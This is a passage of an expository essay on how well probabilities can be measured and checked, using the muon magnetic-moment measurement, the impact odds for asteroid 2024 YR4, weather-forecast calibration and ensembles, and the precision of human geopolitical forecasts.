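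The same problem has had larger consequences for the muon, a short-lived particle about 207 times as heavy as the electron. In most theories that add unknown heavy particles to the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, those particles affect the muon's magnetism about 43,000 times as much as the electron's. Physicists usually quote the muon's anomaly, (g − 2)/2, which is g/2 without the leading 1. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the final result from Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, as 0.001165920705, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion (ppb).

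The experiment sent muons around a magnetic ring 14 metres across. A muon's spin axis turns relative to its direction of travel, at a rate proportional to the anomaly and the magnetic field. When a muon decays it emits a positron, and the direction of the spin affects how likely the positron is to have a high energy. The count of high-energy positrons therefore rises and falls about 229,000 times a second. The team measured this frequency with 24 detectors around the ring and the magnetic field with magnetic resonance probes. Dividing the frequency by the field, and multiplying by known constants, gives the anomaly.

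In the data from 2020 to 2023, repetition reduced the statistical uncertainty but not the systematic uncertainty. The four datasets had statistical uncertainties of about 180 to 280 ppb, and combining them reduced the figure to 114 ppb. The systematic uncertainty was about 76 ppb both in each dataset and in the combination, because nearly all the systematic errors were common to all four.

Better methods can reduce systematic errors that repetition can't. *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024) describes how both statistical and systematic errors halved between the experiment's first and second results. Four times as much data would account for the drop in statistical error. To reduce the systematic error, the team needed better running conditions and special studies of the equipment. For the complete data, *Final Report on the Measurement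 of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical uncertainty of 98 parts per billion (ppb) and a systematic uncertainty of 78 ppb. With unlimited muons, the total uncertainty would fall from 127 to about 81 ppb.

Those 78 ppb are an estimate, and the team's earlier results show that such estimates can need revising. While analysing the last data, the team found three corrections to its previous work, one of them for a sign error. All three shifted the second result in the same direction, by a total of 98 ppb. The team settled these corrections before it knew the new result. Physicists outside the collaboration had set the experiment's clock to a secret frequency and revealed it only after the analysis was complete.

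By 2021, measurements of the muon's magnetic moment had appeared to conflict with theory for about two decades. An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had found a larger anomaly than the Standard Model predicted. Fermilab's first result, *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction. In 2022 Fan and colleagues put the discrepancy at 4.2 standard deviations. If the theory and both error estimates were right, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 37,000 times.

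The discrepancy has since disappeared, although the measured value has barely changed. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) revised the prediction in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*. The table lists the parts of the revised prediction in units of 10⁻¹¹, along with the average of the Fermilab and Brookhaven measurements.

| | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic effects | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
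| Weak-force effects | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 7,045 | 61 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Total prediction | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measurement | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The difference is now 38 ± 63, well within the uncertainty. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from hadronic vacuum polarization, the effect of particles made of quarks that briefly appear and vanish around the muon. This effect contributes only 0.006% of the anomaly but is very hard to calculate.

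For the earlier prediction, in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2020), Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues inferred this contribution from how often electron-positron collisions produce such particles, mostly pairs of pions. Then CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, measured pion production again and got a result that conflicted with earlier ones. *New precise measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026) puts the disagreement between CMD-3 and one earlier experiment, KLOE, at more than 5 standard deviations in part of the energy range. A panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team at length and found no mistake. Aliberti and colleagues saw no scientific grounds for discarding any of the datasets and no meaningful way to average them, so they used lattice calculations, which compute the contribution from the theory of the strong force on a grid.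 This change moved the prediction by more than the uncertainty stated in 2020.

So the figure of 4.2 standard deviations was unreliable, because the prediction's stated uncertainty was too small. But the 2025 agreement between prediction and measurement doesn't rule out unknown particles. At a 5% error rate, the smallest added effect that the comparison can detect is 3.3 standard deviations, or about 210 × 10⁻¹¹. A perfect measurement would lower this only to 205 × 10⁻¹¹, while a perfect prediction with the present measurement would lower it to 48 × 10⁻¹¹.

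Results from the collision data are still changing. Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2026), in *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section*, remeasured pion production with the BaBar detector, using a different method to distinguish pions from muons than in their 2009 analysis. In the same units, the new data give 5,259 for the main part of the contribution, and the new and old data together give 5,178. These two values differ by 81, which is more than the uncertainty on the whole 2025 prediction.

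### The chance that one asteroid will hit

Physicists can repeat measurements of the electron and the muon indefinitely, but asteroid 2024 YR4's pass of Earth on 22 December 2032 will happen only once. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid, which is about 60 metres across, on 27 December 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that the chance of an Earth impact in 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025. Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all* traces the estimate from 1.2% to 2.3%, 2.6% and a peak of 3.1% on 18 February. By the end of the month it was far below 1%, and astronomers soon ruled out an Earth impact.

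To calculate these probabilities, astronomers find the orbit that best fits all the measured positions and the range of other orbits that the measurement errors allow. They then draw thousands of orbits from this range, follow each one forward under gravity and count how many end in an impact. For a possible collision with the Moon on the same date, *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) drew 10,000 orbits, of which 410 hit, for a probability of 4.1% ± 0.2%. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) got 426 hits from another 10,000. The ±0.2% is only the error from drawing a limited number of orbits. Drawing a million would reduce it to ±0.02%, but the chance of impact would still be about 4%, because extra computing adds no information about where the asteroid is.

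The probability of an Earth impact rose before it collapsed because the range of possible orbits was shrinking while Earth remained inside it. Picture the asteroid's possible positions in December 2032 as points along a line, densest at the best estimate and thinning out on both sides in a bell curve. The chance of impact is the share of points that lie on the target. If the target has width w, lies a distance d from the best estimate and is narrow compared with the curve's standard deviation σ, this share is about

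P ≈ w/(σ√(2π)) × e^(−d²/(2σ²)).

As σ falls, the first factor grows because the target covers a larger share of a shorter line. The probability peaks at σ = d. Below that, the exponential factor shrinks faster than the first factor grows, so the probability falls steeply. The table applies this to a target 2,600 km wide whose centre stays 20,000 km from the best estimate.

| Standard deviation of position | Chance of impact |
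|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 40,000 km | 2.3% |
| 20,000 km | 3.1% |
| 10,000 km | 1.4% |
| 5,000 km | 0.008% |

In practice the best estimate also moves with each observation, but a rise followed by a collapse is common in a near miss. It would still have been a mistake to extrapolate the rise. When the probability was 3.1%, its expected value after further observations was also 3.1%. It eventually had to reach either 0 or 1, and the odds of 0 were about 31 to 1.

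The probability of a lunar impact took longer to settle, because the asteroid soon became too faint for telescopes on the ground. After the James Webb Space Telescope observed it in May 2025, the probability was about 4% (Universe Today gives NASA's figure as 4.3%). The next chance to see the asteroid from the ground was in 2028, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that astronomers found two short windows in February 2026 when Webb might detect it.

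de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, report what Webb found. Before these observations, the asteroid's predicted position along a line like the one above was −269,000 ± 23,000 km. Positions between −260,500 and −257,870 km meant a lunar impact, and that band contained 4.2% of the bell curve. Afterwards the prediction was −280,610 ± 720 km, about 28 standard deviations from the band. The asteroid should miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 ± 800 km. On the sky, the difference was tiny. NASA notes that an asteroid on course for the Moon would have appeared about 0.5 arcseconds from where Webb saw this one, or roughly 1/7,000 of a degree. That was still ten times the measurement error.

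The miss is only 1.04 times as probable at 4% as at 8%, so, like one dry year in the flood example, it is weak evidence about whether 4% had been the right number. Confidence in the 4% has to come from checks on the calculation. Webb's measurements put the asteroid half a standard deviation from its predicted position, which is consistent with sound error estimates. Three groups within the team measured its position by different methods, and their results agreed. de Wit and colleagues also allowed for the slight push that an asteroid gets from radiating away the Sun's heat, which widened the uncertainty by only 5%. Deciding how much weight to give each observation still takes some judgement, and this is the subject of *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026).

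The evidence fixed the 4% well, but the figure wasn't resilient, since two short sessions with Webb reduced it to zero. Anyone who understood the orbit calculation could have expected this. So a probability can follow tightly from the available evidence even when better evidence will soon change it.

Five months of observations were enough to put the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 near 4%. Astronomers had no record of its earlier passes from which to count impacts, the way people estimate natural extinction rates from past events. They could estimate the probability because they know very well both the law of gravity, which links an asteroid's position today to its position in 2032, and the size of their measurement errors. Engineers had no comparable law linking the erosion of the Shuttle's O-rings to the loss of a vehicle.

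## Weather forecasts checked against thousands of outcomes

Weather forecasters also work from physical laws, but the atmosphere is much harder to predict than an asteroid's orbit. A small error in the estimate of today's weather can change whether the forecast for a few days later is rain or dry weather. But unlike the astronomers who tracked 2024 YR4, forecasters issue thousands of probabilities and soon learn the outcomes, so anyone can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

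### How a rain probability is produced

A forecasting centre estimates the current state of the atmosphere from observations. It then makes many slightly different copies of that state and runs a simulation from each. Meteorologists call the set of simulations an ensemble and each simulation a member. If 15 of 50 members produce rain over a town on Thursday, the raw probability of rain is 30%. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced ensembles in 1992, as Kocsis and Baran describe in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). Its physics-based system now produces 51 forecasts four times a day, reaching 15 days ahead.

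ECMWF has to choose how much the starting states should differ. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes the two disturbances that ECMWF adds to its best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. One comes from a separate ensemble of estimates of the same moment. The other is a random mixture of singular vectors, the patterns in which a small error grows fastest. ECMWF then tunes the size of these disturbances so that the forecasts are calibrated. So the spread of an ensemble depends partly on how past forecasts turned out, whereas astronomers could derive the spread of possible orbits mostly from known measurement errors.

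With 50 members, the raw probability can only change in steps of 2 percentage points, and it also contains sampling error. If 10% of the members of an unlimited ensemble would show rain, the share showing rain in an ensemble of 50 has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9/50), or 4.2 points. Raw forecasts of 6% and 14% would both be common, and about one ensemble in 200 would show no rain.

Meteorologists next correct the forecasts statistically, by comparing a model's past output with the weather that followed and using the relationship to adjust new forecasts. Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, dates the first such rain forecast for the whole contiguous United States to January 1972, when it replaced one that forecasters had made by judgement.

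One of the methods that Kocsis and Baran use for wind speed shows how this works. It replaces the 50 members with a bell curve cut off at zero, since wind speed can't be negative. If the members have mean f̄ and variance S², the curve has

μ = a + b²f̄ and σ² = c² + d²S²,

where μ sets the curve's location and σ its width. A computer chooses a, b, c and d to give the best scores on recent forecasts. If the model has lately been 1 metre per second too windy everywhere, a comes out near −1. If the members have been too similar to one another, c and d widen the curve.

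### Scoring the forecasts

Meteorologists usually judge rain forecasts by the Brier score, or mean squared error. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Allan Murphy split this score into three parts. Suppose a forecaster uses several probabilities, and on the nₖ days when she says fₖ it rains with frequency oₖ. Over all N days it rains with frequency ō. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

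The first part is reliability, which measures how far the forecasts are from calibration. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero is perfect. The second part is Murphy resolution, for which higher is better. The last part, uncertainty, depends only on how often it rains, so a forecaster can't change it.

Here is an invented record of 100 days.

| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Observed frequency | Share of reliability | Share of Murphy resolution |
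|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 | 0.020 |
| 40% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 0.003 | 0 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0 | 0.050 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.003 | 0.070 |

It rained on 30% of the days, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210 and the Brier score is 0.003 − 0.070 + 0.210 = 0.143. Someone who forecast 30% every day would have been perfectly reliable and scored 0.210. The forecaster's score is 32% lower, a percentage meteorologists call her skill score.

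Reliability is easier to improve than resolution. If days labelled 40% consistently turn out wet 30% of the time, anyone can relabel them 30%. Zhu and Ebert point out that such correction can, in principle, always enforce reliability but can't raise Murphy resolution, because relabelling a group of days doesn't separate the wet ones from the dry ones. Separating them requires better information about the weather.

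A hundred days is too short a record to show that this forecaster needs correcting. If her 40% forecasts were exactly right, 30 of them would produce 12 wet days on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 9 wet days is unremarkable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same categories would typically have a reliability of about 0.005 over 100 days by chance, which is worse than the 0.003 in the table. Chance also inflates Murphy resolution. Assigning the three labels at random would give an average resolution of about 0.004, and assigning eleven would give about 0.021. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this inflation makes the split too optimistic about the score that recalibration could achieve.

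### What the records of human forecasters show

The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977), the classic study of how well people make such forecasts, concluded that forecasters can make them reliably. It drew on operational and experimental programmes in the United States in which forecasters gave subjective probabilities of precipitation and of maximum and minimum temperatures. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) reports that the average skill score for a sample of National Weather Service rain forecasts in the 1977 paper was about 31%. So even well-calibrated forecasts can leave more than two-thirds of the variance in the outcomes unexplained.

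Bickel and Kim tested a commercial forecaster, The Weather Channel. Every day from November 2004 to January 2006, they recorded its rain probabilities for that day and the next nine days in one city in each US state. After dropping eight cities that were too far from a weather station, they had 169,163 probabilities for 42 cities.

Bickel and Kim displayed the results in reliability diagrams, which plot how often it rained against the forecast probability. Perfectly calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. If it rained equally often whatever the forecast, the points would lie on a horizontal line. A third line runs halfway between these two, and along it a category's gain in Murphy resolution cancels its loss in reliability, leaving no skill. They counted a category as miscalibrated if it fell outside a 99% interval around the diagonal.

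The Weather Channel's low probabilities failed this test badly. It gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5% of them. The cause was probably the software that produced the probabilities. Forecasters changed a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program worked out a matching probability. Any figure below 30% counted as a dry forecast, and the program seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. Forecasts of 0% and 100% also failed, since a single contrary outcome is enough to refute them.

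Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% passed, and Bickel and Kim concluded that the public could take them at face value. But the test was weak for some of these categories. The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 70% only 234 times, so the 99% interval runs from about 62% to 78%, which is too wide to distinguish a true rate of 75% from the forecast 70%.

We can tell 70% from 75% only if the 5-point gap is large compared with the standard error of the observed frequency. Two standard errors equal 5 points when 2√(0.7 × 0.3/n) = 0.05, which gives n = 336 forecasts in that one category. Limiting the chance of mistaking 70% for 75%, and of mistaking 75% for 70%, to 5% each takes about 860 forecasts.

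These counts assume independent cases, as do Bickel and Kim's intervals. But one storm can bring rain to several cities and last into the next day, so their outcomes can be correlated. Suppose the 70% forecasts came in groups of three neighbouring cities, with a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes within each group. By the formula for effective sample size, each group would count as 1.5 independent cases, so the 234 forecasts would count as 117, and the required number would rise from 340 to 680. The total of 169,163 also overstates the evidence because it includes forecasts of the same day's weather at up to ten lead times. It covers only about 17,000 separate outcomes.

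This objection doesn't undermine the finding about the 20% forecasts. Rain on 5.5% of days is so far from 20% that it would fall outside the 99% interval even if the 4,930 forecasts were equivalent to only 60 independent ones. Correlation matters much more when judging whether a 70% forecast should have been 75%. Rounding tests can address whether human forecasters can make distinctions finer than the ten-point steps used here.

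### Ensembles from machine learning

Since 2025 ECMWF has run a second set of forecasts using its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, rather than solving physical equations. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the single-forecast version became operational on 25 February 2025. Kocsis and Baran date the operational release of the 51-member ensemble to 1 July.

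The ensemble version trains on a score much like the one meteorologists use to check rain forecasts. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) explains that the model's training objective derives from the continuous ranked probability score. For each possible wind speed z, this score compares the forecast probability of a wind no stronger than z with the outcome, coded 0 or 1. It then adds up the squared differences over all z, which amounts to adding up the Brier scores for every threshold. A model that always made the same confident forecast would score badly, so AIFS learns to turn random noise into realistic differences between ensemble members.

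Evidence on the quality of these forecasts is mixed. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), by the system's developers, describes the ensemble's skill as competitive with or superior to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Kocsis and Baran got a less favourable result for wind speed ten metres above the ground when they compared operational forecasts from both systems at 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. Before statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every lead time. Correction greatly reduced the gap, and most of the remaining significant differences were at short lead times, where the physics-based forecasts were still better.

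These findings don't necessarily conflict. Grid points are about 9 km apart in the physics-based model and about 30 km apart in AIFS, and Kocsis and Baran took each station's forecast from the nearest grid point. A model with a coarse grid may blur the hills and coastlines that affect wind at a particular station but still predict the large-scale weather well. That would also explain why correction helped AIFS so much, since blurring causes recurring errors at each station, which a statistical method can learn to correct.

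The comparison covers about 1.4 million pairs of forecasts and observations at each lead time, but only 153 days, all from one half of one year. It is precise partly because both systems forecast the same weather. A day that was hard for one was usually hard for the other, and much of this shared difficulty cancels when the scores are subtracted, as the magnetic field does in the measurement of the electron. A few months may therefore be enough to show which system did better, but not whether it would also do better from December to June.

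### What more members would add

Machine learning makes much larger ensembles practical. Kocsis and Baran report that AIFS produces forecasts ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. If energy use rises in proportion to the number of members, an AIFS ensemble of 5,000 would use about a tenth as much energy as the present physics-based ensemble, though on a coarser grid.

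The first column of percentages below gives the sampling error when the model's own probability is 10%. The next column gives the error when all members also share a bias that makes that probability wrong by 3 points. The last column gives the chance that no member shows an event to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000.

| Members | Sampling error at 10% | Total error with a shared 3-point bias | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 event |
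|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 5.2 points | 95% |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 3.3 points | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points | 0.7% |

A larger ensemble improves forecasts of ordinary rain only slightly. Sampling error in an otherwise perfect ensemble of M members raises the expected Brier score by a fraction 1/M, so going from 50 members to an unlimited number would improve the score by only about 2%. The benefit can be large for rare extremes. An ensemble of 50 usually contains no example of a 1-in-1,000 flood, whereas one of 5,000 would contain about five. Emergency planners could look at those simulations to see which rivers rose and when.

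Extra ensemble members, like extra simulated orbits for 2024 YR4, add no information about the real world. If a model produces drizzle too readily, all 5,000 members do so, and the 3-point bias remains. Statistical correction can remove a shared bias only when there are enough past cases to reveal it. Pooling ECMWF's two ensembles does not combine independent forecasts either. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* notes that AIFS starts from the same initial conditions as the physics-based system, so an error in those conditions that all members share will affect both ensembles.

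### Long lead times, rare extremes and a changing climate

Forecasts lose skill as lead time grows. The table gives Bickel and Kim's results for The Weather Channel. The last column is the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is the skill score that the best straight-line correction would have achieved on the same data.

| Days ahead | Brier score | Skill score | Skill after ideal correction |
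|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 35.9% | 38% |
| 1 | 0.113 | 32.4% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.140 | 16.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.152 | 8.1% | 8% |
| 7 | 0.167 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 9 | 0.179 | −8.2% | 2% |

Nine days ahead, these forecasts were worse than giving the average frequency of rain every time. Part of the problem was overconfidence. Human forecasters rarely adjusted anything beyond six days, and the probabilities from the computer guidance were much too extreme. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Yet from the lowest category of nine-day forecasts to the highest, the observed frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32%. Correction could have fixed the overconfidence, but it would have left little skill, as the last column shows. The data are two decades old and today's forecasts probably stay useful for longer, but their skill still declines with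 lead time.

Bickel and Kim point out that calibration doesn't have to decline with it. A forecaster with no useful information about the weather nine days ahead can give a 21% chance of rain, roughly how often it rained in these cities. The outcome is then about as uncertain as it could be for that place, but thousands of past days support the probability.

For rare extremes, there may be too few past cases to support any particular probability. Suppose a very large ensemble gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of a destructive storm. The sampling error may be small, but that doesn't show that 1 in 1,000 is closer to the truth than 2 in 1,000. Telling those two probabilities apart takes about 9,700 independent forecasts, or nearly 27 years of daily forecasts in a single place. Pooling many stations shortens the wait if the same model errors apply at all of them. Kocsis and Baran note that a correction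 fitted to a whole region needs a shorter record than one fitted to a single station, but usually doesn't suit large and varied areas.

Training data have the same gap. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* describes an experimental version of AIFS that was first trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. If a storm strikes a given town once a century on average, there is about a two-in-three chance that none struck during those 39 years. The model may have learned from similar storms elsewhere, since its data cover the globe. It is hard to check how well that learning applies to the worst storms, because their rarity limits the test cases as well as the training data.

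A longer record would help if the climate stayed the same, but the climate can change. Seasonal forecasts for 1995 to 1998 scored very poorly because those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 baseline, even though the forecasts distinguished quite well between more likely and less likely outcomes.

Suppose a town's yearly flood risk has risen steadily from 10% to 20% over the past century. The average over the whole record is about 15%, which is 5 points too low for today. The average over the last 20 years is closer, at 19%, but with so few years its standard error is 9 points. Averaging about the last 70 years is the best compromise, but the typical error is still more than 5 points, and another century of older records would not reduce it. The town could also estimate the trend, but it would then have to estimate two numbers from the same few floods or take one of them from a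 climate model.

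## How many digits of a human forecast carry information

Political forecasters have no equations for computing future events, and they have far fewer past cases than meteorologists do. Many still give figures such as 42%. Finding out whether the 2 in that figure means anything takes a large collection of forecasts with known outcomes, because a single outcome barely distinguishes 42% from 40%.

The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, produced such a collection. The team competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as North Korea detonating a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of them "superforecasters".

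### Rounding the forecasts

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 of these forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and recalculated the Brier score. With three equal bins, for example, 70% and 95% both become 83.3%. Because forecasts on the same question share an outcome, the team averaged the scores on each question and treated each question, not each forecast, as an independent data point.

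The bins correspond to the language of intelligence reports. Verbs such as "we judge" amount to two bins (likely or unlikely), and low, moderate and high confidence amount to three. The official list of phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain", has seven. Its bins are narrow near 0% ("remote" covers 1% to 5%) and near 100%, and wider in between. The table shows how much worse the Brier scores became, giving the mean across questions and then the median.

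| Forecasters | Mean Brier score | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% / 0.9% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 31.4% / 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 15.0% / 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% / 0.9% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 48.6% / 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% / 1.7% | 40.4% / 10.2% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 562.0% / 141.7% |

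The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their scores were often close to zero before rounding. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding to seven equal bins moves her forecast to 7.1%, which scores 0.0051. That is about fifty times worse, but the difference is only 0.005. Most of the superforecasters' losses came from forecasts like this one. Rounding to seven equal bins made their scores 86% worse on average for forecasts in the two end bins, and only 1.8% worse for forecasts in the middle bin.

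Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score. The improvement was larger, 7.5%, under logarithmic scoring, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. Overconfidence would explain this, because if events that people call 2% likely happen 7% of the time, moving those forecasts to 7% improves them.

Forecasts bunch up near 0% and 100%, so midpoints may represent the end bins poorly. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study, tried rounding to the average forecast in each bin instead. This reduced the losses for most groups but left them statistically significant. In the draft's data, rounding to the seven official phrases worsened the scores on 72% of 288 questions, where chance alone would have given 50%, plus or minus about 3 points. So the losses for ordinary forecasters were small but consistent.

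Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use, by finding the smallest number at which the loss from rounding was no longer statistically significant. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide. An average forecaster outside that group could use between three and four, according to a regression in the paper. Training and teamwork were associated with more usable bins, while numeracy, education and a habit of giving finer numbers made no detectable difference. About half of all the forecasts were multiples of ten percentage points, and another quarter were multiples of five.

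*Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner's popular book about the same tournament, reports a finer resolution for superforecasters. Econlib (2015) quotes it as saying that they lost accuracy even from rounding to the nearest 0.05, while regular forecasters lost little from rounding to the nearest 0.2. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, repeats the 0.05 figure but notes that it may really be 0.1. The 11.3 bins fit 0.1 better, since rounding to the nearest 0.1 leaves 11 possible forecasts and rounding to the nearest 0.05 leaves 21.

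### Losses too small to detect

The number of usable bins depends on the length of a forecaster's record as well as her skill. People who answered more questions appeared able to use more bins, but Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell how much of this came from experience and how much from the larger samples, which make smaller losses detectable.

Gregory Lewis, in a defence of precise estimates, argues that a loss from rounding can be real even when it is too small to detect. The measured losses are larger for coarser rounding and for more skilled forecasters, as we would expect if everyone lost something but only the larger losses were detectable. Lewis finds it much less plausible that people think in a fixed set of evenly spaced levels with only noise in between. Even someone who can't reliably distinguish 42% from 43% may say 43% slightly more often for the more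 probable of two events.

A rough calculation shows that the second digit of a forecast can be informative on average yet almost useless for comparing two individual events. Suppose true probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across questions, a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, and both follow bell curves. Events she calls 43% likely are then, on average, about 0.9 points more probable than events she calls 42% likely. But if we pick one event from each group, the one she called 43% likely is more probable than the other only about 53% of the time.

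We can also calculate how much rounding should increase a forecaster's Brier score. Rounding to steps of width w moves a forecast by up to w/2 in either direction. If all of these errors are equally common, their average square is w²/12, which is also the expected increase in the Brier score of a calibrated forecaster. For rounding to the nearest tenth, the increase is about 0.0008.

To see how long a record would reveal that loss, we need to know how much luck affects the comparison. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a convenient limit. If two sets of forecasts typically differ by δ (the square root of their mean squared difference), the difference between their average Brier scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of less than δ/√N. For probabilities near 50%, it comes close to that limit. If one set is right, the other should score worse by δ². This expected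 gap reaches two standard deviations when

N = 4/δ².

Detecting a shift of 3 percentage points near 50% therefore takes about 4,400 independent questions. Rounding to the nearest tenth typically moves a forecast by 2.9 points, and detecting that shift takes about 4,800. Even with that many questions, the observed gap will fall below two standard deviations by chance about half the time.

| Rounding width | Expected loss in Brier score | Loss relative to a score of 0.153 | Independent questions needed near 50% |
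|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (two bins) | 0.021 | 14% | 190 |
| 1/3 (three bins) | 0.0093 | 6.1% | 430 |
| 1/7 (seven bins) | 0.0017 | 1.1% | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.5% | 4,800 |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.14% | 19,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.000008 | 0.005% | 480,000 |

The calculated loss is 1.1% for seven equal bins and 6.1% for three, close to the median losses of 1.2% and 7.3% in the tournament. With two bins, the tournament forecasters lost more than calculated, probably because so many of their forecasts were near 0% or 100%, far from the bin midpoints of 25% and 75%.

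With only 380 questions, Friedman and colleagues detected losses of less than 1%, because they averaged many people's scores on each question. Some people's forecasts round up and others' round down, which cancels much of the luck in a single outcome. That luck doesn't cancel in this way for one person's forecasts. Someone who answers ten independent questions a day and gives her forecasts to a tenth of a percent would need about 130 years to show that they beat the same forecasts rounded to whole percentages, and about 16 months to show that they beat those rounded to the nearest 10%.

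Lewis also holds that rounding shouldn't improve a forecast that contains some signal, which is true only if the forecaster doesn't exaggerate her distinctions too much. Suppose each extra point in her forecast goes with only k extra points in how often the event happens, and she rounds to the midpoints of bins of width w, which are accurate. Rounding then adds (2k − 1)w²/12 to her expected Brier score. With k = 0.9, this increase is 80% of what it would be with k = 1. With k below ½, rounding improves her score. For example, if she drops from 45% to 41% on news that justifies only 44%, she would have done better to stay at 45%. Her adjustment still carries information, and anyone who knew her habit could use it by shrinking the adjustment to a quarter.

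### Adding noise instead of rounding

In a small set of forecasts, rounding can improve the score by luck, for instance by moving a 75% forecast to 80% for an event that then happens. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer niplav, therefore proposes adding random noise to the forecasts and increasing it until their scores clearly worsen. The more noise this takes, the less precise the forecasts were.

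The method uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which 51% and 55% are close together and 96% and 99.99999% are very far apart. A computer converts each forecast to log-odds, adds a random number between −σ/2 and σ/2, and converts the result back to a probability. It then calculates the average logarithmic score, where each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It repeats this many times, averages the scores, and finds the width σ at which the average has worsened by 0.01.

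The essay reports these widths for four sets of real forecasts.

| Forecasts | Width of noise that worsens the score by 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, surveys | 1.50 |
| PredictionBook, a website for recording personal predictions | 1.32 |
| Good Judgment Project, prediction markets | 1.28 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | 1.19 |

The essay gives its units as bits, but the figures fit natural logarithms. On that reading, noise of width 1.19 can move a 50% forecast anywhere from about 35% to 65%, and a 90% forecast anywhere from 83% to 94%. Taken at face value, these figures would make even the Metaculus forecasts very coarse.

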